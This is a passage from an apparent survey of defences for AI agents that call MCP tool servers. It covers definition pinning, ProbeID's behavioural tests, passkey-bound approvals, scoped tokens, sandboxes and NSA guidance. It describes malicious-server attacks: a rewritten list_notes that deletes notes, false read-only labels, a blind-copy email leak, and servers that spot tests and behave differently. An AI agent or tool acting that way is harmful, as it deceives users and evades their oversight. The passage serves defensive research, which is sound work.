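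Few servers publish a clearance. Google doesn't, so for Gmail the host relies on its own signed extension, and the closed list provides most of the protection. A clearance also has no expiry date, and Metere leaves a way of revoking stolen keys to future work.

Neither the clearance nor the list covers a tool's definition or its code. If the operator of the notes server rewrites `list_notes`, the tool's name stays on the list. Metere acknowledges that admission can't stop a server from misbehaving within its allowed tools, and suggests a separate monitor that compares later definitions with those first seen.

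### Testing what a tool does

Chen and colleagues found tools whose responses changed while the server version stayed the same. They built ProbeID to detect such changes by calling the tool, without relying on its definition.

When an operator admits a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 test calls from the input schema. They cover extreme values, each permitted option, and calls with and without the optional fields. ProbeID stores the responses as a reference, after removing details that always vary, such as timestamps. Later it picks some of the test calls in secret, sends them again and scores each response from 0 (the same as before) to 1 (completely different). With m test calls, the tool's distance from its reference is the average score:

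D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

If D exceeds a threshold, the host refuses the tool. When several tools have identical descriptions, ProbeID can also pick the one closest to the reference. In a test with eight impostors for each original, it picked the original 95.6% of the time, while methods that use only the descriptions did little better than chance.

Detection depends on how many inputs a change affects. If new code behaves differently on a share φ of inputs, m randomly chosen calls include at least one of those inputs with probability 1 − (1 − φ)ᵐ:

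| Share of inputs affected | 32 test calls | 512 test calls |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 81% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 92% |

These figures are for a host that refuses the tool after a single different response. That is too strict for tools whose answers naturally vary, so Chen and colleagues also tried a threshold that allows small differences. With that threshold, ProbeID missed a change affecting one input in twenty on 14 of 22 local tools, even when it used every stored test call.

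They also tried ProbeID with a working agent on 16 tasks, using servers whose tools they had altered without changing the definitions. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of the tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. ProbeID reduced the share of checkable calls that returned a wrong value from 6.3% to 1.7%. When the servers were unaltered, it refused nothing. By the benchmark's score, the agent completed every task in all these runs, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would have missed the wrong values.

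The remaining errors all came from two tools whose changed behaviour no stored call could trigger. One tool worked on data from earlier calls, but the tests queried data they had never created. The other accepted only seven different test calls. `list_notes` has both problems. It takes no arguments, so only one test call is possible, and its correct answer changes whenever the user writes a note. The operator would need a separate notebook with fixed contents to test it.

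Test calls also actually run the tool, so Chen and colleagues confine them to read-only tools and sandboxes. Otherwise, testing could send 512 emails or delete a user's own notes with `delete_note`. Unfortunately, the tools that a host can most easily test are the ones that do the least damage when they work as described.

A dishonest server could learn to recognise the tests and answer them correctly while treating other calls differently. Choosing the test calls in secret makes this harder, but in the agent experiment the host sent each tool's whole set of test calls at every check. Chen and colleagues don't claim to cover a server that observes those calls and adapts. A server may not need to recognise a test at all. An email tool that adds a blind copy can return the same success message as before, and ProbeID checks only that message.

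With ProbeID, the host may also refuse a tool after its developer improves its answers, until the operator records a new reference. If the tool was already misbehaving when the operator recorded the first reference, ProbeID will keep accepting the bad behaviour.

### Showing the user the real action

Pinning, signatures and tests are meant to show whether a tool is still the one the user approved. Another approach is to limit each approval to one exact action.

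Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls this property consent integrity and takes the idea from digital signatures, where people should see exactly what they sign. It has four conditions:

- A trusted program, called the mediator, writes the prompt from the action itself and not from the agent's account of it.
- The prompt shows the facts that matter for security, such as network destinations and permanent deletions.
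- The agent can't alter the prompt or answer it.
- No other action can run under the user's approval.

To meet the last condition, the mediator computes a hash of the exact action when the user approves it. If the agent then submits a different action, the hashes don't match and the mediator refuses to run it.

No program can work out the effects of every action, so Weng settles for a weaker version of the second condition, in which the mediator may leave an action unclassified but should never present a dangerous action as safe. When the mediator can't classify an action, it marks the action "uninspectable" and asks the user.

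The prototype falls short of that goal and prompts the user often. It marked 87% of 28,798 examples of everyday commands as uninspectable, mostly because the program wasn't on its list of trusted tools. Of 1,330 other commands that misuse ordinary programs, it let 10% run without a prompt, all through trusted tools. A longer list would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through. The 87% probably overstates how often a real user would be prompted, because the everyday examples give obscure programs the same weight as those that developers use all day.

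Weng built the action analysis and hash comparison, but only assumed that the mediator can observe every action and has a secure way to reach the user. The first assumption matters a lot for MCP. If a local notes server ran inside the mediator's confinement, the mediator could detect `list_notes` deleting a file and alert the user, regardless of the tool's label. With a remote server, it could observe only the outgoing call, which is already visible to the host.

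### Binding the approval to one call

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a fuller version called Agent Step-Up. It puts a gateway on a separate machine, out of the agent's reach. When the agent wants to delete "old draft":

1. The agent sends the call to the gateway, which writes out the tool, the type of effect, every argument and the target in a fixed form and computes a hash.
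2. The gateway's policy allows the call, refuses it or requires approval. If approval is needed, the gateway stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
3. The user's phone shows a card that the gateway wrote from the stored call. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user agrees, a passkey on the phone signs the hash and the reference number. (A passkey is the kind of stored key that many websites now accept in place of a password.)
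5. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent has since sent different arguments, nothing runs.

The agent can't use this approval to delete another note, or a new one with the same title next week. A lecture at UT Austin applies the same idea to publishing a quiz, where the approval includes a fingerprint of the questions so that nobody can swap them afterwards.

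Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for verifying security protocols, to prove that each approval allows a call to run at most once. This proof needs no further assumptions. They also proved that nothing runs under an approval except what the user approved, but this proof assumes that the user decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, that only the user can register the first passkey, and that the approval page shows the same call that the phone signs. The third condition has to be assumed because a passkey signs data without displaying it.

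Fifteen language models also reviewed requests in the user's place. They refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the gateway's card. With the card, they also refused 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. No people took part, so the experiment can't show whether a tired user would do as well. Showing the card on the phone rather than on the agent's machine made no measurable difference, but no test involved an attacker who controlled that machine's screen.

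A standing approval is much narrower here than the usual "always allow". The user can permit similar calls, but only for one tool in one session, with a limited number of uses and an expiry time. Amounts may vary up to a limit and some free text may change, but recipients, accounts and file paths must stay the same.

The gateway uses its own policy, not the server's hints, to determine what type of effect each tool has. A false read-only label on `delete_note` therefore doesn't change how the gateway classifies the tool, unless the policy's author believed the label. But the hash covers the call, not the tool's code. If the gateway passes an approved `list_notes` call to a server whose code now deletes notes, the notes are deleted, and the user's signature still correctly shows that the user approved `list_notes`. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) accordingly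 treats the integrity of tools as a separate condition from whether the agent follows the user's instructions.

### Checking closer to the effect

Even if a tool does what its label says, the effect of a call can change after the user approves it. Suppose the user approves deleting "old draft", and a colleague then saves a second note with that title. The call could now delete the colleague's note. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent and proposes a trial run of risky calls. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes an approval that lapses if the target, the value or the state of the data changes. If the call crashes halfway through, the approval is still used up, so a retry can't repeat the deletion.

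Some designs also check the request where it reaches the protected service. In *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026), a trusted adapter in front of each service works out what a request would do, without relying on skill authors' descriptions. For an email, the adapter would list the recipients. An adapter between postmark-mcp and Postmark could have detected the extra address, because the server's code added it before sending the request. However, every service needs its own adapter, and the system has to refuse or tightly confine any code it can't interpret.

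A user who approves actions one by one can also miss harmful combinations, such as reading a private note and then running a web search that contains its text. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the user what workflow the next action would complete, based on a trusted record of where the data came from.

### Limits that don't depend on labels

A cruder defence is to limit what a server can do, which the MCP maintainers call a contract. A login token that only permits reading notes gives the same protection whether the label was false, the definition changed or the operator replaced the code.

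The user sometimes does want to delete a note, and one solution is to connect the server twice. The everyday connection has a read-only token, so the host can run its calls without asking. The second connection has a token that can delete, and the host asks the user before every call. A false label on the first connection then can't lead to deleted notes, though this works only if the notes service offers separate tokens for reading and writing.

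A read-only token doesn't keep the notes private, because a server that can read them can also copy them. A remote operator can do so on its own machine, where the user has no control.

For a local server, a sandbox can help with this. If the notes are stored on the user's disk, the server may need access to only one folder. A sandbox can block every other folder and all network traffic, so a malicious update can't send the notes anywhere. Servers that need the internet are harder to confine. The user can restrict them to a few destinations, but as the postmark-mcp case showed, data can still leak through permitted traffic.

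These limits work best for tools with narrow jobs. A coding agent's shell tool may need to write files, install packages and contact many sites, and a sandbox loose enough for all of that also permits a good deal of harm.

### What the NSA recommends

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance for organisations that use MCP. It describes how a server that users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone's approval, and often without users knowing.

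The guidance supports sandboxing more directly than the other defences in this section. It lists sandboxes, firewalls and proxies as ways to implement its recommendations, and it calls for organisations to separate their data and processing environments and define trust boundaries between them. It also says thorough audit logs are essential and should show a traceable sequence of actions across sessions.

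The guidance criticises servers that don't distinguish permission to read from permission to create, update or delete. In its example, users gave GitHub's server blanket access, so a compromised tool could read private code and publish it. A narrower token would have limited the damage.

The NSA also recommends choosing maintained projects, giving MCP servers the strictest available code audit and running them locally where possible. Running a server locally makes several other defences more useful because the organisation has the code and can audit one version, pin it and decide for itself when to accept the next.

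### The defences against four failures

The table applies when the fingerprint covers the hints and each system works as designed. "Moved address" means a familiar server name now leads to a different machine.

| Defence | False label from the start | Changed definition | Changed code, same definition | Moved address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the definition | Misses it | Stops and asks | Misses it | Misses it, unless the host also pins the address |
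| ETDI | Misses it | Asks again | Misses it, unless the contract or permissions change | Misses it if the new machine sends the same signed definition |
| Attested admission | Limits the server to listed tools | Blocks new tools, misses changes to listed ones | Misses it | Blocks an address outside the signed list |
| ProbeID | Misses it | Misses it if responses stay the same | Catches it if a test response differs | Catches a different tool if a test response differs |
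| Consent integrity | Shows the real effect if the mediator can see it | Shows the real effect if the mediator can see it | Shows the real effect if the mediator can see it | Shows the new destination if the mediator can see it |
| Effect binding | Ignores the label and uses its own policy | Ignores new labels and refuses unknown arguments | Misses it | Doesn't check the server's address |
| Read-only credential | Blocks writes, allows copying | Blocks writes, allows copying | Blocks writes, allows copying | Blocks writes, but the new machine may be able to read |
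| Sandbox with outbound limits (local server) | Blocks anything outside the limits | Blocks anything outside the limits | Blocks anything outside the limits | Blocks destinations that aren't on the list |
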